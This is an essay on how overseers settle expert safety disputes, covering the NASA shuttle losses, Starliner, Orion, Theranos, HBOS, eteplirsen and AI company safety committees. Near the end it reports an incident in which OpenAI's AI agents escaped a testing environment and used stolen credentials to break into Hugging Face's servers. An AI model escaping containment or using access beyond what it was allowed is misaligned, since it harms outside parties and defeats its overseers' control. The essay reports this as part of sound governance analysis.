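OpenAI's directors were mainly judging a person, and nobody has published a full investigation of what they did. Spaceflight has much better records of disputes about a hazard itself. After NASA lost two space shuttles and their crews, investigators questioned the engineers and managers involved and published their findings. Many of NASA's leaders were engineers, but they could not check every seal and thruster themselves, so they relied on advisers much as a non-expert director does.

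### Challenger, 1986

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's booster rockets in segments and sealed the joints with rubber O-rings. Hot gas had damaged some of these seals on earlier flights. On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and they had leaked badly. Cold rubber is stiff, so the engineers feared the rings would seal the joints too slowly.

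On a conference call with NASA that evening, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, according to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts.

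Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. That evening, Lund testified, "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and he did not notice the change until days later. Because damaged seals had held before, the engineers could not prove that the seals would fail in such cold, and nobody could prove that they would hold. The outcome therefore depended on which side had the burden of proof.

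The engineers also presented their evidence badly. A flight at 75°F had leaked too, and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. The people on the call compared only the flights with damage. The Commission later added the others, and found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the engineers' case, because it uses a dividing line chosen afterwards. Anyone on the call could have asked about the flights without damage, even without knowing anything about rubber.

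The four most senior officials whom the Commission asked, including the launch director and Arnold Aldrich, who headed the shuttle programme, said they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. Two NASA managers phoned Aldrich shortly after the conference call and told him about bad weather for the booster recovery ships, but not about the seals. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, testified that he thought the seals were an issue for his own level of management, which had resolved it. He had also waived a launch restriction concerning the seals for six flights in a row without Aldrich's knowledge.

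At 5 a.m., Mulloy and a colleague told William Lucas, who ran the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, that some people at Thiokol had been worried but that the matter was settled. Lucas also saw a fax recommending launch, signed by one manager. He knew that some at Thiokol had first recommended waiting until it was 53°F, and he could have asked what had changed overnight and whether the engineers agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all the engineers were against the launch. A company board that sees only the final recommendation is in the same position, and it can ask for any earlier one that differed.

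### The managers' safety factor

Thiokol's managers could have answered Lucas with something they recalled during their private discussion, which was that a ring had still sealed in tests with large pieces cut out of it. The worst damage on an earlier flight had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman explains what is wrong with this reasoning. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the load it was designed for, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The rings were not supposed to erode either, and nobody understood why they eroded more on some flights than on others. A director can follow this argument without engineering training.

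Feynman also collected estimates of how often a shuttle flight would end in disaster. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said 1 in 100,000. He reports four estimates for the main engines alone.

| Who made the estimate | Chance that the engines fail on a flight | With one flight a day, a failure about every |
|---|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 | 50 to 100 days |
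| NASA engineers | 1 in 300 | 10 months |
| Engineers at the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 27 years |
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 270 years |

The engineers also disagreed among themselves, and the manufacturer's were much more optimistic than NASA's. But NASA's managers gave a risk estimate about 300 times lower than that of the engineers who reported to them. A director who sees such a gap can ask the managers what evidence led them to lower their engineers' estimate. NASA's managers justified their confidence partly by saying that a vehicle with people on board must have a probability of success close to 1. Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

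Managers also pointed to past success. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. But 24 safe flights are only about 1.3 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated, as they are if it is 1 in 100, as engineers estimated. The loss of Challenger was 1,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate. By the time NASA retired the shuttle, it had lost two of 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

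### Did anyone break the rules?

The Commission found that NASA's managers had tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to please a major customer. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disagreed, arguing in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, discussed in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*) that no one had knowingly broken the rules. After each flight with damaged seals, engineers and managers had analysed the damage, agreed that the risk was acceptable, and recorded this through the proper procedure. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. By 1986 the damage seemed routine, and the engineers' objection did not meet the standard of evidence that everyone was used to.

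Some of the testimony supports her. Mulloy said that NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints, so he needed no waiver. Even Boisjoly said that managers had the right to hear an engineer's views and then decide. But Aldrich testified that the programme's rules required managers to report critical problems to him. Both accounts could be partly right if Mulloy thought this problem was not critical.

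Directors who accept the Commission's account will look for suppressed warnings. If Vaughan is right, they may find only complete and honest paperwork, and should instead compare the present standard with the original one. Feynman describes such a change in the standard for the shuttle's engines. Under the usual rules for aircraft engines, a crack in a turbine blade was a failure. After cracks appeared in many blades, officials proposed to count only a blade that had broken completely, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. An AI company might similarly begin by treating any successful attack on its safeguards as a reason to delay a launch, and later come to expect a few. A director can check for this by asking what would have counted as a failure two years ago.

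### Columbia, 2003

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing about 82 seconds after liftoff. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day. The film did not show the damage, so they asked for military cameras to photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three requests for pictures and at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage.

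Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues who needed the pictures, and when nobody named a formal requirement, she ended the effort to get them on 22 January. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who had asked for the pictures, wrote an email warning of grave hazards but did not send it. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts.

As at Thiokol, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule required proof that it was safe. Their position was even harder this time, because they couldn't get the pictures without evidence of serious damage, which only the pictures could provide.

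People who knew nothing about foam could have seen the warning signs. On the second day of the flight, before any analysis had started, managers passed the word that the foam strike posed no safety issue. Engineers then estimated the damage with a mathematical model that researchers had tested only on small debris. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the piece that hit the wing was about 400 times larger than those test pieces. Any director could ask, "What is the largest piece you have tested this on?" A director could ask a similar question about a safety test that a company designed for a much weaker AI model.

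The third sign was in Ham's email. Foam had come off on a flight the previous October, and managers had accepted an argument that it was safe to keep flying. During Columbia's flight, Ham reread that argument and wrote that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". She was mostly thinking about the next launch. NASA was trying to finish a stage of the space station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had given staff a screensaver that counted down to that date. If a manager privately finds the case for safety weak but raises the weakness only as a problem for the schedule, the people above her should want to know.

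Taking pictures would also have required little effort compared with what was at stake. The investigators later concluded that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had found the damage early enough.

### How NASA's dissent procedure works

The investigators recommended a technical authority that would be neither funded by the shuttle programme nor responsible for its schedule. NASA eventually created three, for engineering, safety and health, with a line of authority separate from that of the project managers. It also introduced a formal way to dissent and included it in its rules for spaceflight projects (NASA, 2007). The agency called this a Dissenting Opinion until 2020 and now calls it a Formal Dissent (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023, *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*).

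The current steps come from NASA's agency-wide governance handbook (2023), with details from Hyde and colleagues' slides for staff.

1. Someone who disagrees with a decision either supports it anyway or raises a Formal Dissent.
2. The dissenter asks for a formal record and notifies the technical authority for that subject.
3. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, and then their own positions, reasons and recommendations.
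4. They present these together to the next level of management, which decides.
5. A dissenter who is not satisfied can appeal level by level, as far as the head of NASA.
6. A manager who overrules someone along the way must explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above.

Managers are not allowed to punish anyone for using the procedure. Parts of it would have suited the Challenger dispute well. Under step 3, Lucas would have received a page with both positions instead of a fax with only one, and under step 6, the dispute would have gone to Aldrich. The agreed facts also resemble the first step of the briefing suggested earlier for company boards.

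However, someone has to start the procedure, and Boisjoly and Rocha might not have. Boisjoly felt he had done all he could, and Rocha did not send his email. The dissenter also needs "a clear and sound rationale", and Boisjoly might have failed that test because he could not put a number on his concern. So the worried person still has to prove something.

Under a separate rule in the handbook, a manager who wants to accept a safety risk must first get formal agreement that it is acceptable from the technical authorities and from the people who will be exposed to it, such as the astronauts. This may be the more important protection, since it works even if nobody is brave enough to file a dissent.

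There is little evidence on how well dissent procedures work. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of slides, mentions many cases in which a dissent led to changes. But POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, which covers American government agencies generally, finds few public success stories. Hyde and colleagues warn of what they call churn, in which people still disagree strongly after a decision but nobody files a dissent to force a resolution.

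### Starliner, 2024

In June 2024, astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the International Space Station on the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner. Five thrusters shut down on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. The crew recovered four of the thrusters and docked. Boeing was confident that Starliner could bring the astronauts home. NASA's engineers found that a Teflon part was swelling when heated and blocking fuel to the thrusters, but they could not predict how much the thrusters could be used before the problem returned.

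On 24 August NASA decided to return the Starliner capsule empty. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024) reports that officials called the decision unanimous. When asked earlier about rumours of formal dissents, they had replied that there was no decision yet to dissent from. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said there had been "a tense technical discussion" but no yelling.

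NASA's own investigation, released in February 2026, describes the summer differently. Houston Press quotes an employee who told the investigators, "There was yelling in meetings." *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces a passage in which the investigators write that leaders of Stich's programme and of Boeing seemed ready to accept the risk before they had heard everyone. Some staff thought optimistic presentations were closer to lobbying than analysis. Others stopped objecting, and one recalled people asking, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

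Groups outside the programme, including the technical authorities, felt that managers were ignoring them. Getting more data analysed before the final decision took what the investigators call a governance intervention. The formal dissent procedure therefore deserves little of the credit. It is mainly a way to challenge decisions, and the trouble at Starliner came in the eleven weeks before there was a decision to challenge. It seems to have helped more that the programme could not proceed while others withheld their agreement. A member of NASA's safety advisory panel, quoted in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, confirms that other parts of the agency did not concur.

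The head of NASA could have seen some of this without understanding Teflon. He could have asked each group separately whether it agreed, instead of relying on the manager whose programme was under pressure. He could also have asked what the alternatives were. The investigators heard suggestions that some managers were still thinking as they had in the shuttle years, when a crew often had no other way home. Wilmore and Williams, however, could wait on the station for a SpaceX capsule. They spent about nine months in space and two other astronauts lost their seats, but waiting avoided a risk that nobody could estimate.

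It was also unclear who was in charge of the risk. The advisory panel said NASA should have declared a mishap or a close call soon after the docking, which would have given its safety office responsibility for the investigation. *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*, a report by the agency's inspector general, found that NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap and attributed the delay to ambiguous reporting rules. An AI company can avoid this by deciding in advance which test results automatically move a decision from the product team to the safety team.

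### The Orion heat shield, 2022 to 2026

When NASA's Orion capsule returned from a flight around the Moon without a crew in late 2022, its heat shield lost chunks of charred material that should have stayed in place. In December 2024 NASA announced that gas trapped inside the material had cracked it. The agency said Artemis II, the first Orion flight with astronauts, would use the same type of shield but return on a different path through the atmosphere.

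Some outside specialists thought this was unsafe. One of them, the former astronaut and heat shield expert Charles Camarda, argued that NASA did not understand the cracking well enough to predict it. In January 2026 the new head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to question the agency's engineers in front of two journalists. The meeting reassured Olivas but not Camarda. Isaacman kept the shield, and the four astronauts returned safely in April.

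This was close to an adversarial briefing, and it was much more open than the Challenger call. The person making the decision heard the objection from the person who held it. A listener with no knowledge of heat shields could also have asked what would happen if NASA's explanation of the cracks was wrong. The engineers had an answer that did not depend on their theory about the gas. They had studied what would happen if large pieces of the shield came off and concluded that the structure underneath would protect the crew.

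But the meeting came very late. The shield was already on the capsule, the launch was only weeks or months away, and replacing the shield would have meant a long delay. Isaacman may have been entirely open to changing his mind, but it would have been much easier for him to do so if the meeting had taken place in 2024.

### Safe landings and missing cases

Judging a decision by its result instead of by what people knew when they made it is called outcome bias, and it can mislead in either direction. The result of Artemis II does not prove that Camarda was wrong. Starliner landed safely without its crew in September 2024, which might suggest that NASA had been too cautious, but Stich said he still thought the decision was right because NASA had not been confident in the thrusters.

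One safe landing, like the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger, is very weak evidence about whose estimate of the risk was better. The details of the flight are more informative. SpaceQ (2026), which reprints the investigation's main findings, reports that another thruster failed during the descent and left that system unable to tolerate another fault. After an AI system's launch goes well, a board should ask how many safeguards failed and how close the company came to harm.

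A second problem is that governments investigate disasters, so the best-documented disputes are mostly those in which managers overruled a worried engineer who turned out to be right. Suppose that managers overrule such objections before 100 launches, and two end in disaster. The public will read two long reports, both about engineers who were right, and may conclude that a board should always side with whoever is worried. The other 98 objections leave hardly any public record. Some of them are probably mistaken, and in other cases the crew is lucky.

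Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer too. Mulloy testified that his level of management dealt with many problems that never went to Aldrich, and investigators who know which one destroyed the shuttle can easily pick it out. Starliner is a useful exception because NASA investigated a dispute in which nobody was hurt, though it did so only because the flight went badly. A company that wants to find out how often its worried experts are right would have to record every serious objection before it knows the outcome, including those managers accepted and those they overruled without harm.

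## Disputes that corporate boards and agency heads had to settle

In spaceflight, the managers who ran a programme usually settled its disputes themselves. In a company or government agency, a dispute between insiders can also reach someone at the top who took no part in the work, and that person often asks a reviewer to investigate. The result depends heavily on the reviewer's instructions. For example, a review of whether an executive treated a colleague fairly can't show whether the colleague's warning was right.

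### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run many medical tests on a few drops of blood. In 2008, its directors nearly removed its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, as chief executive, as the journalist John Carreyrou describes in his book *Bad Blood* (2018). In 2022, a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

In early 2008 Theranos's head of sales and its lawyer told a director that Elizabeth Holmes's revenue forecasts were hugely exaggerated. Four directors met while Holmes waited outside, and they agreed to replace her. When they called her in, she spent about two hours admitting to problems with her management and promising to be more open, and the directors changed their minds. She soon dismissed both people who had complained.

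The Theranos directors were right to hear Holmes, but they decided on the spot, and she could have promised to be more open whether or not she meant it. They began by asking whether the forecasts were true and ended by asking whether Holmes, who was 24, could become a better manager. They could learn little about the forecasts from two hours of conversation. OpenAI's directors made the opposite mistake by never hearing Altman's side.

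The forecasts relied on contracts with drug companies, which a director could have read without knowing anything about blood testing. One director, Avie Tevanian, who had led the team behind Apple's Mac OS X, was very impressed when he first met Holmes, according to Good Morning America. Carreyrou reports that Tevanian later asked to see the contracts, never got them, and left the board in 2007 under pressure from its chairman.

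In 2014 a junior employee, Tyler Shultz, wrote to Holmes that the company was discarding inconvenient test results and ignoring failed quality checks. She passed his email to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who sent a scornful reply, and Shultz resigned. Balwani had been a director since 2009, and Fortune (2016) reports that he and Holmes acted as the board's two-person executive group. Two directors therefore knew about the warning, but they also had the most to lose from it.

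Tyler Shultz also told his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who was also on the board. George Shultz believed Holmes. He could not have judged the chemistry, but he could have asked for an outside laboratory to test the same patients' blood and compare the results. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own machines.

### HBOS

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002 to 2005. He later told Parliament, in a memorandum that Kamakura reproduces, that he oversaw executives' compliance with the regulator's rules and reported to the chief financial officer. He warned that the bank was "going too fast" and that its aggressive selling and lending endangered customers and financial stability.

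Moore says that the chief executive, James Crosby, fired him in November 2004 after he presented research to the board's audit committee. Crosby said the job had become redundant. Moore told the journalist Ian Fraser that this was impossible, because the regulator required banks to have someone in that role.

The accounting firm KPMG investigated Moore's allegations and reported in April 2005. According to Compliance Monitor's *Right man for the job*, KPMG found that he had not lost his job for being "excessively robust in the discharge of his functions". The regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), accepted the result. *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations* recounts that the government had to rescue HBOS with billions of pounds in October 2008, and that Lloyds TSB then took it over.

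KPMG was a poor choice of reviewer because it was also the bank's auditor, as Moore complained to the Sunday Herald. If the bank had been taking dangerous risks, people might have asked why KPMG had not noticed. Moore was a former KPMG partner, so the firm had ties to both sides, but only the bank was still paying it. *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* says the FSA hired KPMG for the review, while other accounts say the bank did. Even if it was the FSA, the regulator had its own tie to the bank through Crosby, who had joined the FSA's board in January 2004.

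The question under review was as much of a problem as the reviewer. Crosby resigned from the FSA when Moore's memorandum became public in February 2009, but the regulator still rejected Moore's claims that he had been fired for doing his job and that his successor was unsuitable. Rejecting those claims did not settle whether the bank was growing too fast. The regulator's own evidence on that point partly supported Moore. The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* reports that the FSA found weak risk controls in late 2002 and that PricewaterhouseCoopers confirmed this. Two years later the FSA found improvements, but the risk department still had too little influence over the business. Shortly before Crosby left HBOS in 2006, the FSA told the bank that its growth strategy posed risks.

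In 2013, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that HBOS's risk department had low status and that its successive heads lacked experience in managing risk, which supports Moore's complaint about his successor. It also named Crosby as one of the three people chiefly responsible for the bank's failure.

But nobody has shown that Moore was right about everything. He correctly saw that nobody could restrain the sales staff, but much of his work concerned high-pressure selling to ordinary customers. Most of the losses that sank the bank came from loans to companies, business abroad and the bank's own investments. The dispute over why he lost his job also continued after the parliamentary inquiries.

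After the collapse, a narrow question again caused problems. The FSA investigated Peter Cummings, who had run lending to companies, but decided in March 2010 not to investigate Andy Hornby, the last chief executive. The barrister Andrew Green, in an official 2015 review, criticised the FSA for failing throughout 2009 to properly consider the scope of its investigation.

### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that affects about 1 in 3,600 boys. They have almost none of a protein called dystrophin, so their muscles waste away, and most die before 40. Eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta, helps the muscles of about 13 percent of patients make a shortened form of the protein.

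In 2016 the scientists who reviewed the drug eteplirsen for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to reject it. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve it. Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have made the decision, appealed to the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf. An internal dispute board examined the appeal, and its chair reported to Califf (Borio, 2016, in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*). The FDA published her report with the memos from both sides, so outsiders can follow this dispute much better than the disputes at Theranos or HBOS.

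The evidence was very thin.

| What the researchers measured | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking distance after 24 weeks | 8 on the drug, 4 on a placebo | No benefit |
| Dystrophin after 180 weeks on the drug | 11 of the same 12 | 0.93% of the normal level, with usable earlier samples from only three |
| Dystrophin before and after 48 weeks on the drug | 12 in another trial | Average rise of 0.22 to 0.32% of the normal level |

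By comparison, the FDA had rejected an earlier Duchenne drug after three randomised trials with 290 patients, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*.

The law allows early approval of a drug for a serious disease if the drug changes a laboratory measure in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Woodcock and Unger agreed that dystrophin was the right thing to measure and that eteplirsen raised it slightly, but they disagreed about whether such a small rise was reasonably likely to help anyone.

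Unger thought that patients would probably need at least 10 percent of the normal level of dystrophin. If the normal level were a five-dollar bill, he wrote, the rise would be a penny. His team wanted Sarepta to test much higher doses, since the drug seemed safe and animals had responded far more strongly to them. Woodcock replied that nobody had established a minimum, and that the published studies could not supply one because laboratories measured dystrophin too differently. Even a short delay in losing the ability to walk would matter to these boys. That July, some Duchenne specialists published a letter on UCLA's website agreeing with her that the evidence was sufficient (UCLA, 2016).

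The dispute was partly about how much proof to require. Woodcock said that regulators worry about approving a useless drug but seldom about rejecting one that works, and that patients suffer more from the second mistake. Unger answered that a useless drug would also harm patients by raising false hope, causing infections through the tubes used to deliver it, and making better drugs harder to test. Woodcock also told the dispute board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized", because without approval it could not afford to keep developing such drugs. This may have been true, but it had no bearing on whether eteplirsen worked.

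### What the dispute board could decide

Under the FDA's rules, the dispute board could examine only the process. It had to determine whether Unger had been able to present his views and whether the drug centre had considered all the relevant evidence. The board answered yes to both and advised Califf not to send the case back.

The board's report is nonetheless very critical of the process. Woodcock had leaned towards approval since 2014. In May 2016 she told the reviewers that she intended to approve the drug, though she had not yet seen even drafts of their reviews. One reviewer, who knew the dystrophin research well, did not comment on her draft decision because Woodcock seemed to have made up her mind. The board feared that she had discouraged debate. It credited Unger's chance to be heard partly to his own perseverance, which suggests that a less persistent scientist might not have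 raised the same objection.

The board also noted that no one had formally reviewed Unger's scientific argument. If anyone had reviewed it informally, it was Woodcock herself, and she had "resolved the conflict in her own favor". The drug centre had a procedure for convening a small expert panel, but Woodcock and Unger had agreed to skip it because it could have taken another 50 working days and both thought it would not change Woodcock's mind. The board therefore urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint experts to do it. Luciana Borio, the board's chair and the FDA's acting chief scientist, added her own view that the data did not support approval.

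Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that Califf deferred to Woodcock, saying that he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. He did not appoint a panel. He later explained that his decision "ended up being procedural" because he didn't think a political appointee should decide on individual drugs (BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016)).

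This is a respectable reason for a commissioner to stay out of a scientific question, but it doesn't justify choosing Woodcock's answer, because Unger and the reviewers were career scientists too. In effect, Califf deferred to the most senior of them. An outside panel would have kept politics out of the decision and still given him an independent view of the science. Califf was also a cardiologist and was willing to judge some of the science himself. Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction* quotes him calling for the correction or retraction of a 2013 paper that greatly overstated eteplirsen's effect. The paper's corresponding author said its data were valid.

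### What later evidence showed

The FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016 on condition that Sarepta test whether it helped patients. Ten years later, that is still uncertain. The larger trial treated 79 boys for 96 weeks, and *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy* gives their dystrophin level as 0.63 percent. The boys lost walking ability more slowly than similar boys in older records. But the researchers made that comparison afterwards, because their planned control group had different mutations and so could not provide a fair comparison.

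A 2026 review of Duchenne treatments, *Recalibrating Therapeutic Priorities for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy*, estimates that drugs of this type preserve walking for 1.5 to 1.8 years, which is less than steroids do. If that is right, Woodcock's claim that small increases could help was reasonable. But a placebo-controlled trial of two sister drugs missed its main goal. NeurologyLive (2026) reports that treated boys climbed stairs only 0.06 steps per second faster, which could easily be due to chance. Sarepta partly blamed missed doses during the pandemic, according to BioPharma Dive.

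Individual patients' results can't settle whether eteplirsen works. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *This Pittsburgh man with a rare form of muscular dystrophy is bucking* (2026) profiles a man who is doing unusually well on the drug, but nobody knows how he would have done without it.

Unger was mostly right about two predictions that did not depend on biology. He had warned that approval would set a precedent, while Califf called the case unique in his draft decision. The FDA later approved three similar drugs because of small rises in dystrophin, although *Microdystrophin Expression as a Surrogate Endpoint for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Clinical Trials* shows that all three rises were larger than eteplirsen's. Unger had also warned that eteplirsen would probably stay on the market even if no one confirmed that it worked. During the review of one of the later drugs, another FDA official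 criticised Sarepta for being late with eteplirsen's confirmatory trial (Citeline's *With Sarepta’s Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs*).

### Comparing the three rulings

| | Theranos, 2008 | HBOS, 2004–2005 | Eteplirsen, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who framed the question? | The directors, who ended up asking whether Holmes could improve | Unclear, but the answer was about Moore's dismissal | The FDA's rules, which limited it to process |
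| Who chose the independent reviewer? | Nobody, as there wasn't one | The regulator or the bank, depending on the account | The FDA's rules, which named a standing board |
| Did both sides get a hearing? | Yes, but the staff could not answer Holmes | KPMG examined Moore's claims, but Parliament heard the two accounts only after the bank failed | Yes, at length |
| Did whoever ruled give written reasons? | None that are public | KPMG wrote a report, which the regulator accepted | Yes, and both sides saw a draft |

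The FDA did best on every row except the first, but no independent reviewer ruled on the science. A fair hearing is of limited use if the reviewer is not allowed to consider the main question. Similarly, WilmerHale's published findings left open whether Altman had been candid.

A review of process provides some evidence about substance, but usually not much. Suppose reviewers find that a company followed its release procedure in 90 percent of cases where the safeguards are good and in 80 percent of cases where they are bad. A director who puts the chance of bad safeguards at 5 percent should lower that estimate only to about 4.5 percent after a favourable report. Her vote would not change under either of the earlier cut-offs, 1 percent and 9 percent.

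Written reasons helped in the eteplirsen case, even though they didn't change the outcome. Califf sent his draft to both sides and gave them a day to point out factual errors. Borio noticed that it never mentioned the 0.3 percent rise in dystrophin that the dispute was about. In the final version, Califf addressed whether that amount was sufficient. A board could likewise show the safety lead and the chief executive a draft of its reasons before it rules, preferably giving them more than a day to reply.

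Before the review starts, it should also show them the reviewer's instructions and ask each of them which findings would change their mind. If the safety lead says that nothing the reviewer may consider would answer her objection, the directors need to change the instructions.

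## What safety committees and outside assessors at AI companies have done

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety decisions, can examine test results and stop a release, whereas the FDA's dispute board could rule only on process. OpenAI and Anthropic have also begun to let outside researchers work inside their offices, which could give directors information that management did not write.

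### Who can stop a release

OpenAI's safety committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body led by four directors, including Sam Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on whether his own company was being careful enough. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee, and it gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns (Fortune, 2024).

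Kolter was the only AI researcher among the four members at that point. The others were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone. In September 2026 they were joined by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method that companies use to train chatbots on human feedback. He is far more worried about AI risk than most directors. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He adds that these numbers are his beliefs and don't come from a model.

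Kolter and Christiano enable the committee to question management on substance. The other members may be tempted to leave the hard questions to them, which is the authority bias that Shapira and colleagues warn about. Christiano founded the research centre from which METR, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, split off in 2023, so if he and METR agree about a model, the other directors should count that as somewhat less than two independent opinions.

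Most decisions reach the board's safety committee late in the process. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation. The committee oversees those decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to let OpenAI reorganise its for-profit business on terms that include the committee and require safety and security decisions to come before financial considerations. The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Kolter does not sit on the for-profit company's board but may attend its meetings. Fortune (2025) reports that his committee's authority covers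 harm to users' mental health as well as weapons of mass destruction.

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer first decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Before the release, they send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the evidence and any internal feedback. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can choose a majority of the company's directors. The trust can therefore change who oversees the chief executive, but it does not rule on individual releases. This arrangement predates Anthropic's share listing in November 2026, which may have added to the pressure against delays.

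Few companies have described even this much. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies and gave Anthropic 75 percent for documenting an executive risk officer, while the median company got zero. Seven of the twelve also got zero for involving internal auditors. The typical company lagged furthest behind its competitors' best practices in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and a company that copied the best of each would have scored 75 percent. That gap should be relatively easy to close, because naming a risk officer requires no new science.

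### Has a committee ever overruled management?

No board committee at an AI company is publicly known to have overruled management on a release. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether his committee had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential.

This could mean that the committee works well, because managers who expect a refusal may fix a problem before they ask for approval. It could also mean that the committee approves whatever it sees, or that managers show it less because it can refuse, as Adams and Ferreira's model would predict. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, but a committee member could by counting how often the committee asked for another test, a stronger safeguard or a later date, and checking what happened next. OpenAI could publish those counts without naming a model or revealing a secret.

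### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine its records of the attack. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigation, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both of them and Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases.

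A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor what its models are doing, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups, and to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors.

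Each of them explained the reason differently. The table combines their letter with the public posts described in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The last column is a suggestion.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | What the committee could check |
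|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR, and the rules in force on those dates |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The documents he shared, and his managers' account |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had asked for the old access to end, opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes | Her requests to the IT department, and the mailbox log |

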